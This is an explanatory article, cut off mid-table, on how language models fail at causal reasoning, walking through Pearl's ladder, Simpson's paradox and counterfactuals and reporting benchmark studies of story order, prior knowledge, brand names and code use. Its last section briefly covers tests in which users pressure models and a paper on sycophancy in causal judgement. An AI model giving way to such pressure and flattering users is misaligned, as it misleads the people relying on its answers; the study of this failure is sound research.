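# Unpredictable failures of language models in causal reasoning, and whether they can be interpreted or made robust

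## What is a causal question, and what makes a model's mistakes on one unpredictable?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write and plan. Many of the questions people ask them are causal, meaning they are about what caused something, what an action would lead to, or what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Over the past few decades, statisticians and computer scientists have developed a mathematical theory of causal questions. The theory gives a definite right answer to many of them, so anyone can check a model's answer against it.

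Models answer many causal questions correctly and then fail on others that look no harder, so a good record on past questions may not help users predict which later answers will be wrong. Researchers have tried to map the failures, explain how a model arrives at a causal answer, and find remedies that still work when the wording, story or task changes. Most published tests used models older than the strongest ones of December 2026. A finding about a 2023 model may not hold for its successors, so interpreting a result requires knowing which model was tested and when.

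### The ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal inference, sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. He and his co-author Dana Mackenzie call this scheme the ladder of causation and each level a rung. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) illustrates all three with aspirin, roughly as follows.

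"How often does Anna take an aspirin when she has a headache?" is a question about association, which we can answer from her diary. "If Anna takes an aspirin now, will her headache go away?" is a question about an intervention, and the diary is no longer enough. She may take aspirin only on her worst days, in which case the entries would make it look useless even if it works. Now suppose Anna took nothing yesterday and her headache lasted until evening. "Would it have gone if she had taken an aspirin?" is a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about interventions typically concern the future, and counterfactuals the past.

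According to Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, answering a question on one rung of the ladder requires information from that rung or a higher one. A shop's sales records cannot show what will happen if the shop doubles its price, because past high prices may have occurred under different market conditions. A drug trial answers questions about intervention, but it cannot show how the treated patients would have fared without the drug, because nobody can run the trial on them again. Information that answers a counterfactual question can also answer the corresponding question about intervention. Rung collapse is the error of answering a question about an intervention or a counterfactual using only evidence of association.

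Pearl concluded that machines that learn only from observed data cannot leave the lowest rung. Language models only partly fit that description, because they learn from texts, including texts about experiments, mechanisms and regrets. A model can therefore repeat an answer about an intervention that a person worked out earlier, but that does not show it can work out a new one.

### Graphs, interventions and d-separation

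Moving up the ladder requires assumptions about what causes what. Researchers write these down as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each direct cause to its effect and never form a cycle. The opening chapter of Pearl's textbook *Causality*, *Introduction to Probabilities Graphs and Causal Models*, gives an example. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and the wet pavement is slippery.

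The season here is a confounder of rain and sprinkler, meaning a common cause that makes the two vary together even though neither affects the other. Wetness is a mediator between rain and slipperiness, a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Wetness is also a collider of rain and sprinkler, a common effect of both. A variable's role therefore depends on which path we are considering.

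A graph shows only which variables depend on which. A structural causal model adds a rule for how causes and chance set each variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example, leaving out chance for simplicity. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone overrides the mechanism and holds the flame at 1, say with kerosene and a match, we compute the result by replacing the rule for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaving every other rule alone. The meat then comes out rare, and the knob stays at 3.

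A cook who notices a low flame would infer that someone had turned the knob down, but a cook who lowers the flame by some other means learns nothing about the knob. The notation distinguishes these cases. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to have the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets X to x from outside. On the graph, do(X) erases every arrow that points into X. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) applies this to ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Closing all the ice cream shops removes the arrow from temperature to sales but does not change the crime rate.

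A graph also determines which variables carry information about which others. The test for this, d-separation, checks each path between two variables. In a chain such as rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement, rain and slipperiness vary together, but someone who knows the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from hearing that it rained. The same holds for a fork such as rain ← season → sprinkler. Rain and sprinkler use vary together over the year, but someone who knows the season learns nothing more about one from the other.

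A collider does the opposite. Within one season, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but once we know the pavement is wet, learning that it did not rain tells us the sprinkler was probably on. Knowing that the pavement is slippery has the same effect, because slipperiness is a descendant of wetness, meaning it lies further down the arrows. The textbook's other example is a graduate school that admits people with either high grades or special musical talent. Among its students, the two are negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the population at large, because a student with low grades must have been admitted for musical talent. The correlation comes from looking only at admitted students, not from any effect of music on grades.

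A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or if it contains a collider and the set includes neither the collider nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

When testing models, it matters that a chain, the same chain reversed and a fork all produce the same pattern in the data. The two end variables are correlated, but the correlation disappears once the middle variable is known. Observational data, however much of it there is, cannot distinguish the three graphs without further assumptions, which is what the saying "correlation is not causation" means.

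### A treatment that looks good and does harm

Take 1,000 patients, half of them young and half old. Doctors give a treatment to 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old.

| Patients | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 400 | 320 (0.80) | 100 | 90 (0.90) |
| Old | 100 | 30 (0.30) | 400 | 160 (0.40) |
| All | 500 | 350 (0.70) | 500 | 250 (0.50) |

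Treated patients recover at a rate of 0.70 and untreated patients at 0.50. But within each age group, the recovery rate is 0.10 lower for treated patients. Treated patients do better overall because most of them are young, and young patients recover more often with or without the treatment.

To find out what the treatment does, imagine a decree that everyone shall have it. The decree replaces the doctors' choices, so it erases the arrow from age to treatment. Two things stay as they were. Half the patients are still young, because no treatment policy changes anybody's age. And a treated young patient still recovers with probability 0.8, a treated old one with probability 0.3, because the decree does not touch the process of recovery. But being treated no longer carries any information about age. The recovery rate under the decree is therefore the average of the rates in the two age groups,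 weighted by each group's share of the whole population. With X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for age:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summed over the values of Z

Treat everyone: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

Treat no one: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

With the treatment, ten fewer patients in every hundred recover. The misleading figures come from the same four recovery rates, weighted differently. Among the treated, 80 percent are young, so their overall recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70. Among the untreated, only 20 percent are young, so their rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. In this example, seeing and doing differ only in whether the rates are weighted by the ages of the people in each treatment group or by the ages of all patients.

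This procedure is called backdoor adjustment. A backdoor path connects X and Y and contains an arrow into X, here treatment ← age → recovery. A set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it blocks every such path and includes nothing that X affects. Age meets both conditions. In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, so no arrow enters X and the raw comparison is correct without adjustment.

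Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2011), in *Simpson's Paradox*, gives a similar example, in which a drug raises recovery from 40 to 50 percent overall but lowers it by ten points among men and among women. He then changes the story while keeping the numbers, and the same can be done with the table above. Suppose the rows record blood pressure after the treatment instead of age, with the healthy reading in the top row. Blood pressure is now a mediator, and the treatment helps by giving 80 percent of patients a healthy reading, against 20 percent without it. No arrow enters treatment, so there is nothing to adjust for. The correct comparison is the bottom line of the table, where the treatment raises recovery from 0.50 to 0.70. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide this benefit and make the treatment look harmful.

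The two stories have identical data but opposite correct answers. More data of the same kind could not decide between them because, as Pearl notes in his 2018 paper, a graph with an arrow between every pair of its variables has no testable implications. The answer has to come from knowledge about how the numbers arose. When a question does not supply that knowledge, a language model must rely on its prior knowledge, meaning what it absorbed in training.

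### Counterfactuals in three steps

Backdoor adjustment yields an average over a population. A counterfactual concerns one case about which something is already known, and Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure for it. Infer the hidden state of the case from what actually happened. Change the antecedent, the "if" part of the question, by overriding the rule for that variable. Then recompute the outcome with the hidden state held fixed. Suppose a test score equals twice the hours of study plus a personal constant U:

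Ben studied 3 hours and scored 10, so his U is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4.

Had he studied 5 hours, he would have scored 2 × 5 + 4 = 14.

If U averages 1 across all students, then making a randomly chosen student study for 5 hours leads to an expected score of 11. Someone who answered 11 for Ben would have answered a question about intervention instead of the counterfactual one.

The first step requires knowing the rules themselves, which experiments do not always reveal. *Causality* describes a large trial in which half of the treated patients die and half of the untreated patients die. Joe took the treatment and died. Would he have lived without it? The treatment may do nothing, in which case Joe would have died anyway. Or it may kill half of all patients and save the other half, who would have died without it, in which case Joe would have lived. Both possibilities produce the same trial results.

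A small difference in wording can also change the question. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl's explanation is that the indicative sentence treats Kennedy's death as a known fact, while the subjunctive one concerns an alternative history in which he might have lived. A model that treated the two alike would get one of them wrong, so reliable causal reasoning requires noticing changes in wording that alter the question as well as ignoring those that don't.

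### Recalling, deriving and calculating

People have learned that touching a hot stove burns. They can also work out from the rules of causal inference that a correlation between A and B does not establish that A causes B, whatever A and B are. Jin calls the first empirical knowledge and the second pure causal reasoning. A language model can likewise answer a causal question correctly by recalling a fact from its training text or by deriving the answer from the information in the question, and the answer looks the same either way.

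In March 2023, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues asked GPT-4, through Microsoft's Bing, whether a minor spine injury could cause numbness in the shoulder (*Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, 2023). It answered well, even when they described the shoulder in other words. It could not directly answer questions that required a new conclusion, such as which of two columns of climate measurements caused the other, or which 100 of 1,000 dealers a firm should enrol in a membership programme. The climate question is hard for anyone, since two columns of data do not settle the direction of causation without further assumptions. The result is now dated, but the distinction between these two kinds of question still holds.

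A test of derivation alone has to make recall useless. Jin and her co-authors did this by removing the subject matter. Each of their questions lists which of several variables correlate, and under what conditions, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. The claim follows only if it holds in every graph that fits the correlations. The seventeen models they tested, all from before 2025, scored close to chance. The CLadder benchmark keeps the story but uses invented words and causes that contradict common sense. If the patient example concerned a well-known drug, a model might give the right verdict because its training data described the drug. That would be a shortcut, a surface pattern that yields right answers on a test without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. Using a made-up name for the drug removes this shortcut.

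Arithmetic is a further source of error, and not a causal one. A model that sets up 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 and gets 0.65 has understood the problem and botched the sum. Researchers limit this confusion by keeping the graphs small, or they sort the mistakes by where they happen. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) distinguishes five places, and each has a counterpart in the patient example:

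- recognising what kind of causal question it is (taking "does the treatment help?" for a question about who recovers more often)
- choosing what to adjust for (overlooking age)
- finding the formula (weighting by the age of the treated instead of the age of everyone)
- putting the right numbers into it
- doing the sum

In the model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the failures clustered at the top of this list, in recognising the task and choosing the adjustment. These are causal mistakes that a calculator would not have prevented. Models trained on worked examples made the same kinds of mistake on familiar-looking tests. On more complex tests, the researchers put most of these models' failures in a residual category labelled "unexpected".

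### What "unpredictable" means

People who call a model's mistakes on causal questions unpredictable may mean that its overall score doesn't show which questions it gets wrong, that the questions it misses don't look hard to people, or that it misses a question after correctly answering a nearly identical one. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

Two models with the same score can differ in which kinds of question they get wrong. For example, both could score 90 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, 100 of them about colliders. One might err on a tenth of the questions of every kind, while the other gets all the collider questions wrong and everything else right. A user with a collider question would then have a 90 percent chance of a correct answer from the first model and no chance from the second.

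It is less clear whether human judgement of difficulty is a better guide, but the most relevant recent evidence suggests that it is of some use. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday causal reasoning problems. The people averaged only 71 percent, and people and models tended to make mistakes on the same categories of problem. How people perform on a question therefore carries some information about how a model will perform. But their performance is an imperfect measure of how hard the question looks to them, because people often get questions wrong that they thought were easy. People and models also differ in how they reason. On problems built around a collider, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that people allowed more for causes the question had not mentioned, while many models applied the stated rules more literally. A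 person who has such unmentioned causes in mind may misjudge where a model that applies the rules literally will go wrong.

The most troubling of the three for a user is failure on a question nearly identical to one the model has already answered correctly, since people usually trust anybody because of their success on similar questions. Researchers study this failure with perturbations, which are changes to a question that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as renaming the variables or rewording the text. A model is robust if it answers all these versions correctly. Some of the older models that Jin and her co-authors trained on their correlation problems did well until the names or phrasing differed from the training examples. *A Survey on Enhancing Causal Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the same prompt, given twice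 for the same task, can lead to different results. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, minor changes to a prompt frequently caused failures in both models and people.

Newer models can be much less sensitive to rewording, though. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, published in February 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same judgements when the researchers replaced the subject matter with abstract labels or loaded the question with irrelevant text, whereas smaller and older models shifted noticeably. The study covered only collider graphs, so it does not show that the same model would be as steady on a confounder or a counterfactual. It does show that instability under rewording depends on the model and the task and is not inherent to language models.

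A mistake can be unpredictable in any of the three senses without being random. The same study found that small causal networks with a few adjustable numbers could predict the judgements of both people and models, including the wrong ones, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of many kinds of reasoning errors, finds recurring patterns among them. A mistake that surprises people at first can still follow a regular pattern. Some models, for example, tend to treat the event that a story mentions first as the cause of the event it mentions next. Few readers would expect this mistake, but someone who knows about the tendency can often trigger it by telling the same story in reverse order.

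## How do the order of events, prior knowledge and labels mislead models?

This two-sentence story is adapted from one that GPT-4o wrote for a study of causal reasoning. A charity fundraiser was possible because a wine tasting had attracted generous patrons. The wine tasting took place because an art exhibition had brought in a cultured crowd.

Each "because" shows which event caused which: the exhibition led to the tasting, and the tasting led to the fundraiser. But the events appear in the opposite order, so a reader who assumed that each event caused the next one mentioned would reverse the chain and deny that the exhibition led to the fundraiser. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, used about 2,500 stories to test whether models make this mistake.

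### Stories told backwards

The researchers started from a causal graph and had a model write a story to fit it, so they knew the right answers in advance. The model first invented hundreds of unrelated events. The researchers drew between 4 and 20 at random and linked them into a chain, and the model wrote one sentence per link, making clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause. The cause came before its effect in "forward" stories and after it in "reverse" stories. The researchers then gave a model the story without the graph and asked it yes-or-no questions about whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly.

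GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did very well on forward stories of every length. It did much worse on reverse stories, and its accuracy fell further as the causal chains grew longer. Asking it for a chain of thought, or reasoning written out before the final answer, made no significant difference, and neither did showing it worked examples, even though one of them was in reverse order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, also from 2024, had the same weakness.

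The effect of length is hard to interpret because longer stories also lead to questions about more remote causes. Two events picked at random are on average 1.7 links apart in a chain of 4 events and 7 links apart in a chain of 20. But remoteness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o could handle remote causes when the story presented events in the order they happened.

A human check rules out serious ambiguity about the order of causes in the reverse stories. Three graduate students from outside the team read 150 of the invented stories, with two reading each story, and for 98 percent of the stories both put a list of the events in the correct causal order. The students did not answer the yes-or-no questions that the models got wrong, so the study has no human score to compare with the models' scores on those questions.

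The researchers also tried graphs with forks and colliders. In one story, heavy rain cuts the power and floods the streets, and the dead traffic lights and flooded roads together cause a traffic jam. GPT-4o did slightly worse on these stories than on simple chains, but whether a story was told forward or in reverse made a far larger difference. The questions tested only what caused what, not inferences from one cause of a collider to the other.

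### Stories that contradict prior knowledge

Another set of stories told events in the order they happened, but the events were unlikely. In one, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her thinking. The correct answer to whether the job made her happier is therefore yes. GPT-4o was usually right when a story agreed with its prior knowledge and usually wrong when the two conflicted.

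An earlier version of the paper, *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), reports that the model would acknowledge in its chains of thought that the link was in the story. It would then reject the link as "not logical and counter-intuitive" and answer no, even when the prompt told it to ignore outside information. In these cases the model had already found the right answer in the text, so a longer or more careful reading would not have helped.

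To check that this wasn't limited to invented stories, the researchers used CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. They linked claims into chains of three to nine events. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for some stories, and the researchers made the others by joining the original sentences from the web. They counted a link as conflicting with prior knowledge if the model, when asked separately, answered both that the cause did not typically have that effect and that it would be atypical if it did. One example is a path from streambank erosion to higher prices. GPT-4o's accuracy on forward stories, in percent, was as follows.

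| Sentences | Prior knowledge | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-4o | agrees | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| By GPT-4o | conflicts | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| From the web | agrees | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| From the web | conflicts | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Some of the errors on web text may be defensible. One story joins a sentence about fatigue causing accidents in mines and factories to a sentence about accidents as the leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34. These are different accidents, so a careful reader might not conclude that fatigue caused the injuries. But only "yes" is scored as correct, because the graph contains a path from fatigue to injury. This objection is weaker for the sentences GPT-4o wrote to follow from one another, and there a conflict still lowered scores by 33 points.

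On the invented stories that contradicted prior knowledge, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the smaller Llama models. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the bigger models had learned more from their training data and so had more prior knowledge to override. But this doesn't explain why the smallest Llama was no better than GPT-4o at handling conflicts in the CauseNet stories.

The 2024 version also tested reversed order and conflict with prior knowledge together. On web text that agreed with prior knowledge, reversing the story lowered GPT-4o's direct accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent. Where the text conflicted with prior knowledge, reversal lowered it from 48 to 27 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. (That version used a looser definition of conflict, which covered 39 percent of the pairs instead of about 5 percent of the links, so its figures are not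 comparable with those in the table.) Order hardly matters when prior knowledge supplies the answer. It matters mainly when the events are unfamiliar or surprising, which is when a user most needs the model to rely on the text.

### Why does an extracted graph help?

For the last column of the table, the researchers instead gave the model a list of the events and asked it to arrange them in causal order. A simple program then used that order to answer each question, with a yes if A came before B. This removed most of the errors caused by prior knowledge. It raised accuracy on the invented reverse stories by roughly 50 percent, to the level of the forward stories. GPT-4o could evidently work out the right order, even though its yes-or-no answers contradicted it.

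Then the researchers gave the model both its own graph and the story, and explained that each item on the list caused all the items after it. The improvement vanished on reverse stories. This is odd, because the model could have copied the answer from the graph.

Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building a graph forces the model to reason about the whole story, and that the model goes back to the shortcut when it sees the story again. In the 2024 version they acknowledge that they have not proved this. Their experiment cannot prove it, because when the graph worked, the final step differed in two ways: the model did not see the story, and the program answered the question instead of the model. They did not test whether the model could answer from the graph alone. If it could, the story would be the cause of the errors, and if not, the problem would be how the model answers yes-or-no questions,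 with or without the story.

The format of the graph may also explain part of the success. For the CauseNet stories, the prompt required a single chain containing every event. Any two events in such a chain are connected, so the model can't mark erosion and prices as unrelated and can only choose which comes first. That alone would prevent most errors from prior knowledge, even if the model read the story no more closely. It would also fit the results on CauseNet stories with forks and colliders, where extracting a graph didn't significantly improve accuracy, though GPT-4o was already fairly accurate on those and had less room to improve. The format can't explain the success on reverse stories, because putting the events in the right order still takes some understanding of the sentences.

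Extracting a graph has also not always worked. In the 2024 version, graphs extracted from reversed web text gave the right answer 58 percent of the time when prior knowledge agreed with the text and 53 percent when it conflicted, which is little better than guessing. In the 2026 paper, extraction makes reverse stories about as easy as forward ones, and the researchers do not say what changed. Since it didn't help the first time, drawing a graph is probably not enough by itself to make a model read the whole story. Extraction looks useful for a story already known to be a single chain, but there is little evidence that it helps with anything else.

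### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

The 2026 paper repeats the invented-story tests on GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model trained to reason at length before it answers. The gap between forward and reverse stories closed. The paper also reports that models with more reasoning ability did significantly better on stories that contradicted prior knowledge. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step had helped little, so training a model to reason seems to matter more than prompting it to.

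GPT-5 Thinking made a few mistakes on forward stories, where several older models had been perfect. Yamin and colleagues take this as a sign of actual reasoning, because a model using the shortcut would have got those stories right. This is weak evidence, since models make mistakes for many reasons. GPT-5 Thinking's equal accuracy in both directions is much better evidence that it wasn't relying on order.

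The closest test of 2026 models covers temporal rather than causal reasoning. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested four models on how pairs of events in a narrative were related in time. On before-and-after pairs, GPT-6-Luna's accuracy was 44 percent when the narrative told the events in order and 28 percent when it reversed them. Gemini's accuracy fell from 45 to 21 percent, and DeepSeek and Qwen also did worse on reversed pairs. About three-quarters of the wrong answers from GPT-6-Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek on reversed pairs matched the order in which the narrative told the events.

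That looks like the old shortcut, but the models also saw the events in a list, and its order could have misled them too. A statistical analysis with controls found no significant effect of reversal for any of the four models, but it could not have detected one because of how the researchers had built the pairs. When they separated list order from narrative order, Gemini's accuracy fell sharply whenever the list contradicted the true order of events, whether the narrative ran forwards or backwards. Some 2026 models are therefore still sensitive to the order in which they receive information, at least on questions about time. It is unclear whether the strongest of them would get the art exhibition example backwards, though the result for GPT-5 Thinking suggests that they would not.

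### The same drink under two names

A single word can also lead a model to use prior knowledge on a question that the data should settle. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated records of 200 people's consumption of a drink, lifestyle, health awareness and health. Lifestyle and health awareness were confounders of consumption and health. The drink improved health in one dataset and harmed it in another. The researchers presented each dataset under two brand names, HealthPlus and UltraSugar, and asked three models to judge the drink from the data alone.

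| Name | True effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave opposite verdicts on identical data when the drink's name changed, and the name alone predicts every one of their answers. Reversing the true effect did not change a single verdict. A name like UltraSugar is arguably a legitimate clue, and a reason to require strong data before believing the drink is good for anybody, but the models should still revise that expectation when the data contradict it.

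All three models got two of the four answers right, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a different kind of error. It called the drink beneficial every time, regardless of the name or the data. It may have been misled by the confounders, since a harmful drink would look good in a raw comparison if health-conscious people drank more of it. Or it may have leaned towards favourable verdicts. Four answers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

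A perturbation test that only renamed the drink would catch the errors of GPT-4o and Gemini, but Claude would pass it with perfect consistency. To catch Claude's error, the tester also has to change the data so that the right answer changes, and check that the model's answer changes with it.

### Bias or chance in Dutch research funding

Du and colleagues also tested models on real data from a 2015 study of grant applications in the Netherlands, broken down by gender and discipline. They asked whether the figures revealed a bias in favour of men, and every model answered wrongly. Some attributed the raw difference in success rates to gender, and others answered that the data showed Simpson's paradox.

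Simpson's paradox could explain the gap only if women applied disproportionately to the disciplines where grants are hardest to win, and Du and colleagues concluded that they did not. There was also no good evidence of bias within any discipline. Men did better in some fields and women in others, by about as much as chance would produce. The difference in medical sciences was statistically significant when tested alone. But a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, applied to nine disciplines, will give at least one false alarm 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹), so a single significant result is weak evidence of bias.

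The right answer is therefore that these data do not show a bias, which is a weaker claim than saying that there was none. The models that diagnosed Simpson's paradox may have been recalling a textbook case. Many statistics courses teach the paradox with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where women had applied more often to the competitive departments. The Dutch data look similar unless one checks where the women applied. If the models were recalling the Berkeley case, their knowledge of the paradox misled them, as the name of a drink did.

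### What happens when the hints disappear?

These two cases accompany a larger benchmark called CausalPitfalls. It has 15 challenges, including Simpson's paradox, selection on a collider, mediation, telling cause from effect, and applying a finding from one population to another. Each challenge has five datasets (75 in all), and each dataset has more than 500 records. The researchers simulated the data from structural causal models so that they would know the true effects.

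Each challenge also has five versions of its question, each with fewer hints than the last. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The middle version mentions only "relevant confounders". The hardest version asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome, which is how most people would put the question.

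Du and colleagues tested ten models, the newest of which, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. When the models answered directly from the data, they all earned less than 20 percent of the available points on the hardest questions. The small reasoning model o4-mini did best, with 61 percent on the easiest questions and 18 percent on the hardest. GPT-4.1 fell from 38 to 8 percent.

These models could probably often deal with a pitfall when it was pointed out but seldom noticed it themselves, though the scores exaggerate the problem. The easier questions also list what a good answer should contain, such as adjusted rates with confidence intervals, and the grading rubrics for many challenges award points for including such items. A model given only the bare question might have spotted the confounder and still lost points for omitting items the question didn't request. The researchers also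 limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which is tight for some of the rubrics.

### Does running code help?

In the direct version of the test, the model read the raw data as text and had to answer without code. In the other version it saw the column names and ten sample rows, and wrote a Python program to analyse the full dataset. The researchers ran the program and gave the model the results to interpret. In a variant of this, a model whose program crashed had one chance to fix it. The average scores of seven of the ten models, in percent, were:

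| Model | Direct | With code | With code and one fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 32.4 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 17.6 |

Writing code helped the stronger models but hurt the weakest, whose programs often failed to run. When the weak models had one chance to fix their programs, they regained the performance they had lost.

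Code raised some of the scores that Du and colleagues report and lowered others, although they write early in the paper that it brings substantial gains on every task. On Simpson's paradox, o4-mini's score rose from 47 to 76 percent and GPT-4.1's from 26 to 62 percent. But o4-mini's score for telling cause from effect fell from 41 to 23 percent, and its score on counterfactual questions fell from 19 to 17 percent.

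This pattern makes sense because detecting Simpson's paradox requires counting recoveries by age group in a table of 500 patients, which is tedious by hand but easy with code. A counterfactual question first requires choosing the right procedure, and a program that carries out the wrong one gives a precise answer to a different question. Code did nearly double o4-mini's score on the questions without hints, from 18 to 33 percent, perhaps because printing recovery rates by group makes some pitfalls hard to miss.

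GPT-4o produced all these scores by marking each answer against a rubric. To check its marking, three doctoral students in statistics independently marked 150 answers, spread evenly over the types of pitfall and levels of difficulty. On average, GPT-4o's mark differed from the students' mean mark by 11 percent of the available points. Du and colleagues call this close agreement, and it is close enough to support the large differences, such as the collapse in scores when the hints are removed, but it gives less support to small ones. The researchers report the size of the disagreements but not their direction, so GPT-4o could have been consistently lenient or harsh. On counterfactual questions the average disagreement was 15 points, and nine of the ten models scored less than that when they answered without code.

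## Do models act on the causal flaws they notice and keep to right answers under pressure?

A model can notice a confounder and still fail to account for it in its answer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged a claim that eating more chocolate raises a country's output of Nobel laureates. It acknowledged that national wealth drives both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, but still concluded that "the evidence weakly supports a positive relationship".

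Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *CausalT5K* to illustrate one of several failures that an ordinary accuracy score would hide. Each of the 5,147 cases in the benchmark pairs a short story with a causal claim. Some claims are sound because the story describes a valid study design, such as a randomised trial or a lottery for places. Others contain a trap. In one story, a fund advertises that it has beaten the market for ten years, but the company launched 20 funds and markets only this survivor. The benchmark covers ten kinds of trap and eight valid designs, with 688 cases about association, 3,218 about intervention and 1,241 about counterfactuals. Many cases come in a neutral version and a version in which the user pressures the model.

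Contributors wrote about 920 of the cases, language models produced variations on them, and reviewers removed duplicates and weak cases. In the last phase, agreement with the answer key reached 94 percent. That is high for stories in ordinary language, but the remaining disagreement means that differences of a few points between models mean little.

The researchers ran most tests on small subsets, and the set of models changed from test to test. One model's identity is also uncertain, because Geng and colleagues attribute several results to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), while *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) reports identical figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). Chang is an author of both papers, and one of the labels must be wrong. The tables below call this model "Claude Sonnet (4.5 or 3.5)".

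### Models that reject too much

A model can avoid every trap by rejecting every claim. To detect this, the researchers report two rates, the share of valid claims that a model accepts (which they call utility) and the share of invalid claims that it rejects (safety). They measured both on 100 cases about association, half of them valid. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Accuracy |
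|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5 or 3.5) | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40 | 96 | 68 |

Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 48 of the 50 invalid claims but also 30 of the 50 valid ones. Nearly all of its errors were rejections of valid claims, so its accuracy of 68 percent reflects a tendency to reject claims more than a general weakness. In one case, somebody strikes a match, friction creates heat and the sulphur ignites. Haiku denied that striking the match caused it to light, because oxygen and the composition of the match head were also necessary. It required a cause to be enough on its own, while people usually ask only whether the match would have lit without the strike.

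Fifty valid claims are too few to rank the models precisely. Chang's 95 percent confidence intervals for the acceptance rate are 26 to 55 percent for Haiku and 45 to 74 percent for Claude Sonnet. These overlap, so the two models may be equally sceptical. But the gap between Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo is far too large to be due to chance.

### What does the rung-collapse rate measure?

To measure rung collapse, Geng and colleagues used 1,360 intervention cases in which a correlation makes a claim tempting but the right answer is no. Their collapse rate is the share of these cases in which the model accepts the claim.

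| Model | Collapse rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5 |

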